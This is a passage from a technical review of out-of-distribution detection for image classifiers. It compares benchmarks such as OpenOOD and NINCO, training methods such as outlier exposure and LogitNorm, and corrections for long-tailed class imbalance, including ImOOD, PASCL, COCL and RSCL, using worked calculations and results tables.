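| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-Hard, NINCO | plants (iNaturalist), textures, varied photographs (OpenImage-O) |

SSB-Hard contains classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection that resemble those of ImageNet-1K.

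Some detectors need statistics such as class means, which OpenOOD computes from the training pictures. For detectors with settings to choose, OpenOOD tries a short list of values on a validation set of known and unknown pictures, then uses the best combination on every test set. *One Model, Many Behaviors* follows this procedure and tries eight combinations for ODIN, from four temperatures and two step sizes. Liang and colleagues tried 210 combinations and chose again for each unknown set. OpenOOD removes much of the advantage of choosing settings separately for each unknown set, but it still tunes detectors on a sample of unknown pictures, which a real user may not have.

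### Known objects in the unknown pictures

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") after finding objects from the ImageNet-1K classes in many supposedly unknown pictures, including 59.5% of those they inspected from Places. NINCO has 5,879 pictures from 64 classes, and they checked that each one shows no known object. They also made synthetic test images that imitate problems such as a sensor failure.

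A simple calculation shows how much contamination can distort a result. Suppose that pictures with known objects score like ordinary known pictures, so that a threshold accepts 95% of them. If the detector accepts a share r of the truly unknown pictures, its measured error on Places is

FPR95 = 0.595 · 0.95 + 0.405 · r

A perfect detector, which accepts none of the truly unknown pictures (r = 0), would have an FPR95 of 57% and an AUROC of only 70%. Contamination also shrinks the measured differences between detectors. If one accepts 10% of the truly unknown pictures and another 30%, their measured FPR95 values are 61% and 69%. The real effect is probably smaller, because a known object in the background may not raise the score that much.

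### ODIN, LogitNorm, Generalized ODIN and OE on small pictures

On OpenOOD, LogitNorm improves far-OOD detection for all four sets of known classes, but Ding and colleagues found a near-OOD gain only for CIFAR-10. ODIN seems to do worse than the MSP baseline on near-OOD inputs. Regmi measured AUROCs of 82.9% for CIFAR-10 and 74.8% for ImageNet-1K with ODIN, while Ding and colleagues measured 88.0% and 76.0% with the MSP.

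Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, also tested Generalized ODIN and OE. Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field that tests classifiers on new classes from the same collection, or a similar one. Work on OOD detection usually takes its unknown pictures from other collections, which differ in style as well. The researchers ran the same methods on both kinds of test, with a ResNet-18 and five training runs. The figures are average AUROCs, and CIFAR-10 provides the known classes in the first column:

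| Method | Six other collections | Four open-set tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Cross-entropy, energy score | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| ODIN | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| Generalized ODIN | 97.2% | 86.2% |
| OE, MSP | 98.6% | 93.2% |

(The paper prints 90.9% as ODIN's average over the six collections, but the six results average 92.2%.)

Generalized ODIN beats the MSP by almost four points on other collections and trails it by almost three on the open-set tests. In Hsu and colleagues' DomainNet experiment, the method likewise detected new styles better and new classes worse. OE leads in both columns, but on the open-set test where both the known and the unknown classes came from Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC was 78.7%, below the 79.8% for plain cross-entropy.

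### OE on larger collections

Wang and colleagues then moved to larger pictures and a ResNet-50. They trained OE with either scenes from Places or YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs, as outliers. The unknown pictures showed new classes, which they divided into easy and hard ones. The figures are AUROCs with the largest logit as the score:

| Known and unknown classes | Cross-entropy | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
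|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds, easy | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Birds, hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Cars, easy | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Cars, hard | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft, easy | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

OE with Places was slightly better than cross-entropy on ImageNet and worse on everything else. OE with YFCC15M was worse in every row.

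Wang and colleagues attribute OE's earlier success to overlap between its training outliers and the usual test images. They measured this overlap by distance in feature space. A few hundred thousand small web images cover much of what the standard CIFAR tests contain, but no obvious collection covers everything that could differ from ImageNet. This explanation fits earlier results, such as Lee and colleagues' finding that training on house numbers helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect only house numbers.

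Overlap alone doesn't explain why the larger and more varied collection did worse than a collection of scenes. One likely reason is that 15 million web photographs include many birds, cars and aircraft, so OE trains the network to be unsure about objects it should recognise.

The same study tested whether detectors flag known classes in a changed form, such as blurred photographs or drawings. OE scored lower than cross-entropy here too. On drawings and other renditions, its AUROC was 80.5% or 82.0%, depending on the outliers, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. If OOD means an input from none of the training classes, a detector should accept a drawing of a known object, so OE's lower scores are not a fault.

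### Accuracy and detection in 56 networks

Most comparisons use a network trained with a standard recipe. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, published in January 2026, Gerhard Krumpl, Henning Avenhaus and Horst Possegger examined how much that recipe matters. They took 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1K. Some were trained on augmented images, some on adversarial images, and some with recent recipes for higher accuracy. None of the recipes was designed to improve OOD detection. The researchers tested 21 post-hoc detectors on every network, using eight OOD datasets: OpenOOD's five near and far sets, two sets of small greyscale images (digits and clothing), and NINCO's synthetic images.

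The original ResNet-50 classifies 76.19% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly. Among networks below that accuracy, more accurate ones tended to detect unknown pictures better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Among networks at or above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08. Most of the less accurate networks had been trained adversarially, which lowers accuracy, so that training may partly explain the 0.38 correlation.

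A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, but some of the training recipes that raise accuracy harm detection badly. MixUp trains on blends of two known pictures with blended labels, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another. TorchVision 2, a modern recipe, combines both with softened labels and stronger changes to the pictures. The last three columns of the table show FPR95. Krumpl and colleagues used OpenOOD's code, so they probably count unknown pictures as positive, as Zhang and colleagues do.

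| Training | Accuracy | All detectors and test sets | Largest logit, iNaturalist | ReAct, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 42.1% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 52.9% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 58.9% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 62.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct, which caps unusually high activations before computing the score, was one of the best detectors on the original network but almost useless on the most accurate network.

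Part of the decline comes from changes in the logits. In ordinary training, widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the loss. With a blended picture whose target is 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest when the cat logit leads the dog logit by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Krumpl and colleagues found that the largest logits of known pictures became more alike and overlapped more with those of unknown pictures as training moved from the original recipe to MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. The feature vectors also became shorter and varied less. With TorchVision 2, the share of features close to zero was more than a hundred times as high as in the original network.

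LogitNorm also removes the reward for longer logits, yet it improves far-OOD detection, so shorter logits don't necessarily harm detection. Their effect depends on whether the logits of unknown pictures shrink more than those of known ones, which they do under LogitNorm.

MixUp harms the detection of some kinds of unknown picture much more than others. When Wang and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 network with MixUp, the energy score's average AUROC on other collections fell from 94.5% to 83.5%, and the MSP's fell from 93.4% to 87.8%. On the open-set tests, neither changed by more than 0.3 points. This helps explain why MixUp-style blending improved the detection of new bird and aircraft classes in the MixOE experiments, even though it was very harmful in the larger comparison.

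The detector and the training recipe have to suit each other. Krumpl and colleagues found that the kind of unknown picture accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, particular combinations of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. SCALE, which rescales a network's features, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between networks. GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations in many layers with those of the training pictures, came second and was more consistent. On average, its AUROC was only 1.7 points lower than on the original network.

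A detector that does best on the original ResNet-50 may therefore do poorly on the networks people use in practice. Likewise, a new loss's gain over plain cross-entropy could shrink or grow if both networks were trained with a modern recipe, and none of the 56 networks was trained with LogitNorm or OE.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better training methods and scores cannot solve the underlying problem. The scores measure how unsure a classifier is about the class or how far an input is from the training images, and neither is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

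They also found that detectors often make poor use of helpful features. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in feature space, including many that do not help separate known from unknown pictures. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the researchers needed the unknown pictures to choose these directions, and the best directions for one set of unknown pictures made detection worse on others.

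A model of the known data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose known inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred at 0 and unknown inputs come from an equally wide curve centred at 2. A perfect model of the known inputs gives −2 and 2 the same density, so it scores them as equally familiar. But the odds that an input is unknown are about 3,000 times higher at 2 than at −2.

Li and colleagues also object that OE makes a classifier less accurate on known classes when the pictures differ from its training set. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with outliers and three times without, using shrunken ImageNet pictures as the outliers. OE improved detection on most of OpenOOD's unknown sets, though not on MNIST digits. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the same classes from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise,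 blur, fog and similar damage.

Some of that drop may come from the choice of outliers. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 also consist of ImageNet pictures, so the network may have learned to be unsure about anything in that style. But this cannot explain the result on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures. A network that is unsure about every slightly unusual picture is a poor choice for uses such as a camera that has to work in fog.

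Li and colleagues warn that adding a class for unknown inputs, the most natural remedy, works only if the outliers used in training resemble the unknown inputs the network receives later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. The network could then reject bottles and cans, which are like cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

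### How strong the argument is

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that no method can compute the probability they ask for without assumptions about the unknown inputs. In the example with the two curves, moving the unknown inputs from 2 to −2 reverses the correct ranking without changing the known data. Since nobody knows where future unknown inputs will lie, every detector has to use a substitute for that probability. The substitute can still be useful if known inputs usually score higher than unknown ones.

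The 56-network comparison also shows that detectors need not confuse difficult known pictures with unknown ones. Krumpl and colleagues calculated separate AUROCs for known pictures that the networks classified correctly and incorrectly. KNN measures the distance to nearby training pictures:

| Detector | Correct known against incorrect known | Correct known against unknown | Incorrect known against unknown |
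|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

As Li and colleagues describe, the MSP is good at detecting misclassified known pictures but often confuses them with unknown ones. GRAM cannot detect misclassifications at all, but it separates unknown pictures equally well from correctly classified and misclassified known ones. On the original ResNet-50, all 21 detectors separated misclassified known pictures from unknown ones better than guessing.

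These averages include digits and synthetic images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Most detectors did much worse on the near sets, where new classes share many features with known ones. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to near-OOD inputs and does not show that detection fails in general.

Several outlier methods leave accuracy on ordinary test pictures almost unchanged, but that is little evidence of how they affect accuracy in fog or with a different camera. Anyone who trains with outliers should also test the classifier on altered pictures of the known classes.

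### A test on apple leaves

Shah's experiment with apple leaves is a test on a practical task, with 15,675 photographs taken in orchards. The training outliers came from ImageNet-O, and the unknown pictures show cars and textures as well as flowers. Accuracy is the average over the five classes, and the other figures are AUROCs:

| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
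| MSP | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score, no retraining | 93.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| OE | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy loss | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| Added class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The plain baseline was no better than guessing on cars and flowers. The paper's text gives the baseline an AUROC of 58% on flowers, which is about what 41.5% becomes if the ranking is reversed. The energy score without retraining was barely better. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class helped a lot and needed no outliers. Unlike softmax probabilities, these outputs can all be low at once.

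The network's features distinguished flowers from leaves better than its confidence did. Shah scored each picture by the distance from its features to those of the five nearest training leaves. This score had an AUROC of 81% on flowers without any retraining and 98% after training with the energy loss, so the gains from a better score and better training added up.

Most methods detected cars about as well as flowers, although a person would find it much easier to tell a car from a leaf than a flower from a leaf. This is another reason to be wary of labelling test sets near or far by what their images show.

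The added class performed almost perfectly on all three sets, even though its training outliers came from a different collection. This weakens the conclusion from the cup and skyscraper experiment, which used only two classes of outliers. With 1,600 varied pictures, an added class can detect kinds of objects that the training outliers were not chosen to represent. However, ImageNet-O is broad, and the test pictures were all clearly different from apple leaves.

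Some methods were difficult to train on a data set of this size. OE did not train reliably from scratch, so Shah fine-tuned an already trained classifier instead. WOODS, which learns from unlabelled pictures, at first lost 20% of its validation accuracy because one of its penalties kept growing. Training became stable only after Shah capped that penalty.

The unknown pictures in the test include no leaf with a new disease, though failing to detect one would probably be the mistake that matters most to a grower. The original data contained rarer diseases and leaves with several diseases at once, but Shah removed these to simplify the task. Good results on flowers do not show that a classifier would recognise an unfamiliar disease.

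### Large pretrained and vision-language models

Networks trained on very large collections learn a wider range of features, so they might detect unknown classes well without special training. CLIP, a vision-language model, learned to match web pictures with their captions. DINOv2 learned from a very large set of pictures without labels. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet-1K classifiers built on both in 2025. ImageNet-OOD contains ImageNet-21K classes that do not overlap with those of ImageNet-1K. The figures are FPR95, here the share of unknown pictures accepted:

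| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| Large CLIP network | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| Largest DINOv2 network | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Pretraining clearly helps, but even the best network accepts nearly half of the pictures from new classes. The choice of score also matters more for the better network. On ImageNet-OOD, using the largest logit instead of the MSP improves the result by 11 points with DINOv2 but makes it slightly worse with ResNet-50.

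A more modern architecture does not bring the same benefit without the extra data. In 2026, Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K. These networks, the same type that CLIP and DINOv2 use here, classified images more accurately than the ResNet-50 networks but were no better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

Very large training sets also make the tests harder to interpret. Some networks in Li and colleagues' wider comparison of 54 models had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the "unknown" pictures in ImageNet-OOD. These networks had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than others with about the same accuracy. When training pictures are collected from the web, it is often impossible to know which classes they include.

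Wang and colleagues tested the vision-language model CLIP with class names and no further training, with a new linear classifier on top, and with all its weights fine-tuned. Only the version with the linear classifier followed the relationship between accuracy and detection that they had found for ordinary networks.

Other results suggest that changing the training still helps when a network is already pretrained. Shah's leaf classifier started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and training with outliers raised its AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to as much as 99.9%. Ilyas and colleagues also started from large pretrained networks. After training on painted-in objects, their street-scene detectors beat the strongest earlier method, which searches by text prompt.

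Pretraining and special training can therefore complement each other. It is less clear how much OE or LogitNorm would add to the best pretrained classifiers, since Li and colleagues tested OE only on a small network trained from scratch.

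## When some classes are rare in the training data

Most of the networks compared so far learned from about the same number of pictures of each class. Datasets gathered in practice are usually long-tailed, meaning that a few classes (the head) have many examples and many classes (the tail) have few. Researchers imitate this by removing pictures from a balanced dataset. CIFAR10-LT takes the classes in alphabetical order and keeps fewer pictures of each successive one, from 5,000 airplanes down to 50 trucks. Its imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, is 100. The test set stays balanced, so a mistake on a truck counts as much as a mistake on an airplane.

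### Two opposite errors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 with six detection methods, once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR10-LT. SOFL, OECC and NTOM are earlier methods that also train on outliers. NTOM gives the outliers a class of their own and picks the most informative ones in each pass. The AUROCs are averages over six unknown sets:

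| Method | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, long-tailed | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.9% | 72.3% | 93.5% | 72.3% |
| OE | 96.7% | 89.9% | 92.8% | 73.3% |
| Energy loss | 96.6% | 89.3% | 93.1% | 74.7% |
| OECC | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.0% | 60.2% |
| SOFL | 96.7% | 91.1% | 89.1% | 54.4% |
| NTOM | 96.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 66.4% |

Every method lost between 4 and 14 points of AUROC. CIFAR10-LT has only about 12,400 training pictures instead of 50,000, so part of the loss may come from having less data rather than from the imbalance.

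The pattern of detectors' mistakes suggests that the imbalance contributes to them. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) set the thresholds of three detectors so that each caught 95% of the unknown pictures. The known pictures that the detectors wrongly flagged came disproportionately from tail classes, while the classifier assigned most of the unknown pictures they missed to head classes. The correctly handled pictures showed no such pattern.

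Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted the features of an OE network. Horses and ships, two of the rare classes, overlapped heavily with the unknown pictures, while airplanes, automobiles and birds lay well apart from them.

### Why equal probabilities are a poor target for outliers

An ideal OE network outputs the mixture d·q_y + (1 − d)/K, where d is the probability that a picture is known. This probability depends on how common each class was in training. Suppose a certain kind of picture is 20 times as common among trucks as among outliers and never occurs in other known classes, and training uses equal numbers of known pictures and outliers. If trucks make up a tenth of the known pictures, then d = 2/(2 + 1) = 67%, and the confidence is 70%. In CIFAR10-LT, trucks make up only 0.4%, so d = 0.08/(0.08 + 1) = 7%, and the confidence is 17%. This low confidence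 would be correct for the training data, in which nearly all such pictures were outliers, but the network would flag most trucks of this kind.

The uniform target adds a second problem. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, call it an ineffective prior for long-tailed data. If two classes make up 90% and 10% of the known pictures, training with ordinary cross-entropy pushes the classifier towards probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a picture that carries no information about its class. This probably explains some of the cases where unknown pictures are mistaken for head classes.

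OE's target for outliers is (0.5, 0.5) instead. The gradient of its loss with respect to the logits is (0.4, −0.4), so training on each outlier lowers the head logit and raises the tail logit. But the classifier should also give a higher tail logit to pictures from the tail class. Using (0.9, 0.1) as the target would remove this conflict, but outliers would then have a confidence of 90%, so the MSP could not detect them.

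Handling rare classes better does not by itself make a classifier better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined OE with three standard remedies for rare classes: giving them more weight in the loss, rescaling the weights of the last layer, and logit adjustment, which requires a rare class's score to exceed the others by a larger margin. The AUROC on CIFAR10-LT was between 89.3% and 89.6%, slightly below the 89.9% of OE alone. Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023) reached the same conclusion in *EAT* with two stronger long-tailed classifiers, RIDE and GLMC.

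### Correcting for class frequency with ImOOD

ImOOD, the method of Liu, Fu and colleagues, estimates what a detector would output if all K classes were equally common. Write i for the event that input x belongs to some known class, P(y) for the frequency of class y in training, and P(y | x, i) for the ordinary softmax probability. The probability that x is known and belongs to class y is

P(y | x) = P(y | x, i) · P(i | x)

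By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) also equals P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x). With balanced classes, 1/K replaces P(y). If the overall density P(x) stays the same, dividing one version by the other gives

P_bal(y | x) = γ_y(x) · P(y | x) / P(y), where γ_y(x) = (1/K) · P_bal(x | y) / P(x | y)

Adding this up over all classes gives the main result:

P_bal(i | x) = β(x) · P(i | x), where β(x) = sum over y of γ_y(x) · P(y | x, i) / P(y)

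The factor β is 1 if the classes are balanced. Suppose instead that the class frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1 and the constant weight γ is 1/2. An input that looks like the tail class, with softmax probabilities (0.2, 0.8), gets β = ½ · (0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.1) = 4.1. One that looks like the head class, with probabilities (0.95, 0.05), gets β = ½ · (0.95/0.9 + 0.05/0.1) = 0.78. The correction therefore makes tail-like inputs more likely to pass and head-like inputs less likely to, which counters both errors.

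The assumption about P(x) is doubtful, because making trucks more common also makes pictures of trucks more common. In the example, a tail-like input with P(i | x) = 0.5 would have a corrected probability of 2.05, which is impossible. If only the class frequencies change and the pictures within each class stay the same, β multiplies the odds that the input is known, not the probability. The odds then rise from 1 to 4.1, so the probability rises from 50% to 80%.

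The learned probability is biased only relative to a setting where all classes are equally common. If trucks are as rare in use as they were in training, the uncorrected probability is correct, and correcting it means accepting more unknown inputs in order to reject fewer trucks. That can still be worthwhile when the rare classes matter most.

ImOOD applies the correction during training. A detector output g(x), which shares its features with the classifier, learns to separate known pictures (t = 1) from outliers (t = 0). With σ for the sigmoid function and BCE for the usual two-class cross-entropy, the loss is

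L = BCE(g − Δ, t), where Δ = log((β − 1) · e^g + β)

With this Δ, σ(g − Δ) equals σ(g)/β. Training fits σ(g)/β to the imbalanced data, so σ(g) should estimate the balanced probability. The detector therefore does not use β or Δ at test time. When g = 0, the loss rises from 0.69 to 2.11 on the tail-like known picture and from 0.69 to 1.03 on an outlier that looks like the head class. Liu, Fu and colleagues set Δ to zero wherever it would weaken the ordinary loss, and penalise values of β · σ(g) above 1.

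They argue that the larger loss pushes g up for tail pictures. But the loss for a known picture equals −log σ(g) + log β, and log β does not contain g, so the extra loss adds no pressure on g unless the training code treats Δ as a fixed number. For outliers the pressure does grow, from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example.

### What the ablation shows about ImOOD

The weight γ is hard to calculate, because it depends on how well a few training pictures represent a class. Liu, Fu and colleagues compared several ways of setting it on CIFAR10-LT. The FPR95 here probably counts unknown pictures as positive:

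| Weight γ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.06% | 33.39% |
| Constant | 89.75% | 32.67% |
| Learned, one per class | 92.04% | 31.24% |
| Learned, varies with the input | 92.23% | 29.95% |

The AUROC falls slightly with a constant weight, the version that can be calculated from the class frequencies. Nearly all of the gain comes from learning one weight per class. The learned weights were higher for head classes than for tail classes, so they partly undo the division by class frequency. Since a learned weight can take any positive value, β can become any positive function of the input. The ablation is therefore better evidence for a flexible learned correction than for the formula ImOOD starts from.

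Applying the formula to an already trained detector helps a little. Multiplying the detector's output by β with a constant weight raised the AUROC from 90.06% to 90.34%. Using per-class weights fitted to those of another trained network raised it to 90.86%. Training with ImOOD also improved other detectors, by 1.6 points for OE, 1.1 for the energy score and 1.0 for the Mahalanobis distance.

### Separating tail classes from outliers with PASCL

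PASCL, the method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose, acts on the features. A small extra network converts each picture's features into a vector z. For a tail picture x, let P be the other pictures of its class and A all the other tail pictures and outliers. PASCL adds the following contrastive loss to OE:

L_c(x) = −average over p in P of log [exp(z(x)·z(p)/τ) / sum over a in A of exp(z(x)·z(a)/τ)]

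The loss is low when x is more similar to its own class than to anything else in A. For example, suppose τ = 0.1 and A contains one picture of the same class, whose similarity to x is 0.8, and one outlier. The loss is 0.69 if the outlier's similarity is also 0.8, 0.13 if it is 0.6, and 0.002 if it is 0.2.

This loss excludes head classes because they already lie apart from the outliers and have so many pictures that they would dominate it. It uses outliers only as pictures to move away from, and does not pull them towards each other, because they show unrelated things. With house numbers as the unknown pictures, neither restriction alone raised the AUROC above OE's 95.1%, but both together gave 96.6%. The results varied by about one point between training runs.

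A second training stage improves classification. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's activations using averages over the training data, and training with outliers means these averages cover both known and unknown pictures. PASCL therefore trains a second copy of these layers and of the last layer on known pictures only, with logit adjustment. Each test picture passes through the network twice, once for detection and once for its label.

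Compared with OE, PASCL improved accuracy more than detection. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on CIFAR10-LT, 4.1 on CIFAR100-LT and 7.9 on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet-1K, while AUROC rose by 1.2, 0.4 and 1.7 points. OE's AUROC on CIFAR100-LT had a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance. NTOM and SOFL had higher AUROCs on CIFAR10-LT than PASCL's 91.0%, although they classified the known pictures much less accurately.

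### Reweighting scores and outliers

Jiang and colleagues proposed class-prior correction in 2023, which uses the class frequencies to adjust a trained classifier's scores without retraining it. Liu, Fu and colleagues compared it with ImOOD on the long-tailed ImageNet benchmark that Jiang and colleagues had used. They trained ImOOD with synthetic outliers from VOS because class-prior correction uses no real outliers. ImOOD's AUROC was 1.2 to 3.6 points higher on the four sets of unknown inputs.

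Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from an imbalance in the outliers. A trained classifier assigns far more outliers to some known classes than to others. They count these predictions to estimate a frequency P_j for each class j and compute, for each outlier,

Z = sum over j of p_j(x′) · P_j

Z is high when an outlier resembles a class that attracts many outliers. The energy margin loss then becomes

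L_out = average of Z · max(0, m_out + αZ − E(x′))²

so such outliers get both a stricter margin and a larger weight. (The paper prints the difference inside the maximum with the opposite sign, which would penalise outliers for having a high energy.) Suppose that 80% of the outliers fall into one class and 20% into another. An outlier with the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) has Z = 0.74, and one with (0.1, 0.9) has Z = 0.26. With m_out = −5, α = 10 and an energy of −6 for both, the losses are 52 and 3.4, whereas the ordinary energy loss would be 1 for both. Outliers that resemble a class attracting few of them get a weaker push, which should do less harm to the known pictures of that class.

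Balancing raised the AUROC from 91.9% to 92.6% on CIFAR10-LT and from 76.4% to 77.8% on CIFAR100-LT. When Choi and colleagues reversed the weights on CIFAR10-LT, the AUROC fell to 90.8% and accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 64.2%. When the training classes were already balanced, the method made almost no difference.

The training schedule had a larger effect than the balancing. The ordinary energy loss reached 91.9%, already better than PASCL, when Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a finished classifier, but only 89.3% when training started from scratch. OE did better from scratch (89.8%) than with fine-tuning (85.0%).

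*Open-Sampling* (2022) uses outliers to even out the class frequencies. Each outlier gets a wrong label, drawn at random from the known classes, with rarer classes drawn more often. If two classes make up 90% and 10% of the known pictures, adding an equal number of outliers, with 10% labelled as the first class and 90% as the second, makes both classes equally common. On average, the random labels act like a target that favours the rare classes, whereas OE uses a uniform target. The paper's guideline is that the outliers' realism and number matter more than their diversity, whereas the usual advice for OE stresses diversity.

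### Outlier classes and rare classes as outliers

With an added outlier class, there is no need to decide how to spread an outlier's probability over the known classes, but the added class creates another imbalance. If training uses as many outliers as pictures from known classes, half of all examples belong to the outlier class and only 0.2% are trucks. The network may then favour the outlier class whenever it is unsure about a picture from a rare class.

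*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduces COCL, which uses one outlier class and corrects this bias. During training, COCL enforces margins in feature space that separate outliers from head classes and from tail classes, which addresses both errors. It also calibrates the logits to account for the outlier class, so that adding this class does not lower accuracy on the known classes.

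*EAT* uses several outlier classes because outliers show many different things, and it lets the outliers' labels change during training. It also creates versions of the rare-class pictures with more varied surroundings, and it combines several classifiers. The outlier classes and altered pictures can be added to other methods. Adding EAT to RIDE and GLMC substantially improved their detection but slightly reduced their accuracy.

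The hierarchical outlier loss, which Roy and colleagues developed for medical images in 2022, deliberately treats rare classes as outliers. A clinic might prefer this if it wants a doctor to look at every rare condition. The classifier then rejects rare classes that it could have learned to name, and under the usual definition of OOD those rejections would count as errors.

### Results on long-tailed benchmarks

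Liu, Fu and colleagues collected results for most of these methods on the CIFAR sets at an imbalance ratio of 100. The FPR95 again counts unknown pictures as positive. Their text defines it with known pictures as positive, but they reuse figures from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who counted the unknown ones as positive.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT AUROC | CIFAR100-LT AUROC | ImageNet-LT AUROC | ImageNet-LT FPR95 |
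|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.3% | 61.0% | 53.8% | 90.2% |
| Energy loss | 89.3% | 71.1% | 64.8% | 87.7% |
| OE | 89.8% | 72.9% | 66.3% | 88.2% |
| PASCL | 91.0% | 73.3% | 68.0% | 87.5% |
| Open-Sampling | 91.9% | 74.4% | – | – |
| Class-prior correction | 92.1% | 76.0% | – | – |
| Balanced energy loss | 92.6% | 77.8% | – | – |
| EAT | 92.9% | 75.5% | 69.8% | 87.6% |
| COCL | 93.3% | 78.3% | 73.9% | 76.4% |
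| PASCL with ImOOD | 92.9% | 74.2% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| COCL with ImOOD | 93.6% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 75.0% |

Training on outliers accounts for most of the improvement over the MSP. ImOOD improves PASCL a lot on ImageNet-LT but improves COCL by only 0.3 points on CIFAR10-LT, perhaps because COCL already corrects much of the same bias. Even the best methods flag about three quarters of the known ImageNet-LT pictures to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

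Small differences in the table mean little. For Open-Sampling on CIFAR10-LT, Choi and colleagues report an AUROC of 90.2%, while the table gives 91.9%. The original table also gives the balanced energy loss an FPR95 of 73.1% on CIFAR100-LT. Choi and colleagues report 73.1% as the AUPR and 61.2% as the FPR95, so someone probably copied the wrong column.

The severity of the imbalance also matters. At an imbalance ratio of 50, OE's AUROC on CIFAR10-LT was 93.1%, and PASCL with ImOOD reached 94.4%. Adding ImOOD to PASCL raised AUROC by 0.4 points at that ratio and by 1.9 points at a ratio of 100.

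The specialised methods help least with unknown classes that resemble the known ones. With CIFAR100-LT as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, adding ImOOD to PASCL lowered the AUROC from 62.3% to 61.5%. Balancing the energy loss lowered the AUROC from 61.2% to 59.4%.

### Methods from 2025

Refined separate class learning (RSCL), from Feng and colleagues, combines an outlier class with two contrastive losses. One pulls each tail class together and away from the outliers, as in PASCL, and the other pushes outliers away from the head classes. RSCL lowers the temperature of these losses during training, and more so for larger classes:

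τ_c = τ · (1 − √(e/E) · √n_c)

Here, e is the current pass through the data, E is the total number of passes, and n_c is the size of class c divided by the length of the vector of all class sizes. On CIFAR10-LT, the temperature falls by about 89% for airplanes and 9% for trucks. A lower temperature makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity.

RSCL also selects its outliers. It sorts them by the total probability that the classifier gives to tail classes and divides them into three equal groups: those that resemble tail classes, those that resemble head classes, and those in between. It uses a mixture of all three for the first three quarters of training and only the middle group after that.

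On CIFAR100-LT, an ordinary outlier class had an AUROC of 73.9%, compared with 72.9% for OE and 73.1% for PASCL. The two contrastive losses without the refinements raised it only to 74.2%, and the full method reached 76.1%. On CIFAR10-LT, RSCL reached an AUROC of 93.5%. Its accuracy on the tail classes was 70.4%, compared with 60.9% for OE and 65.4% for PASCL.

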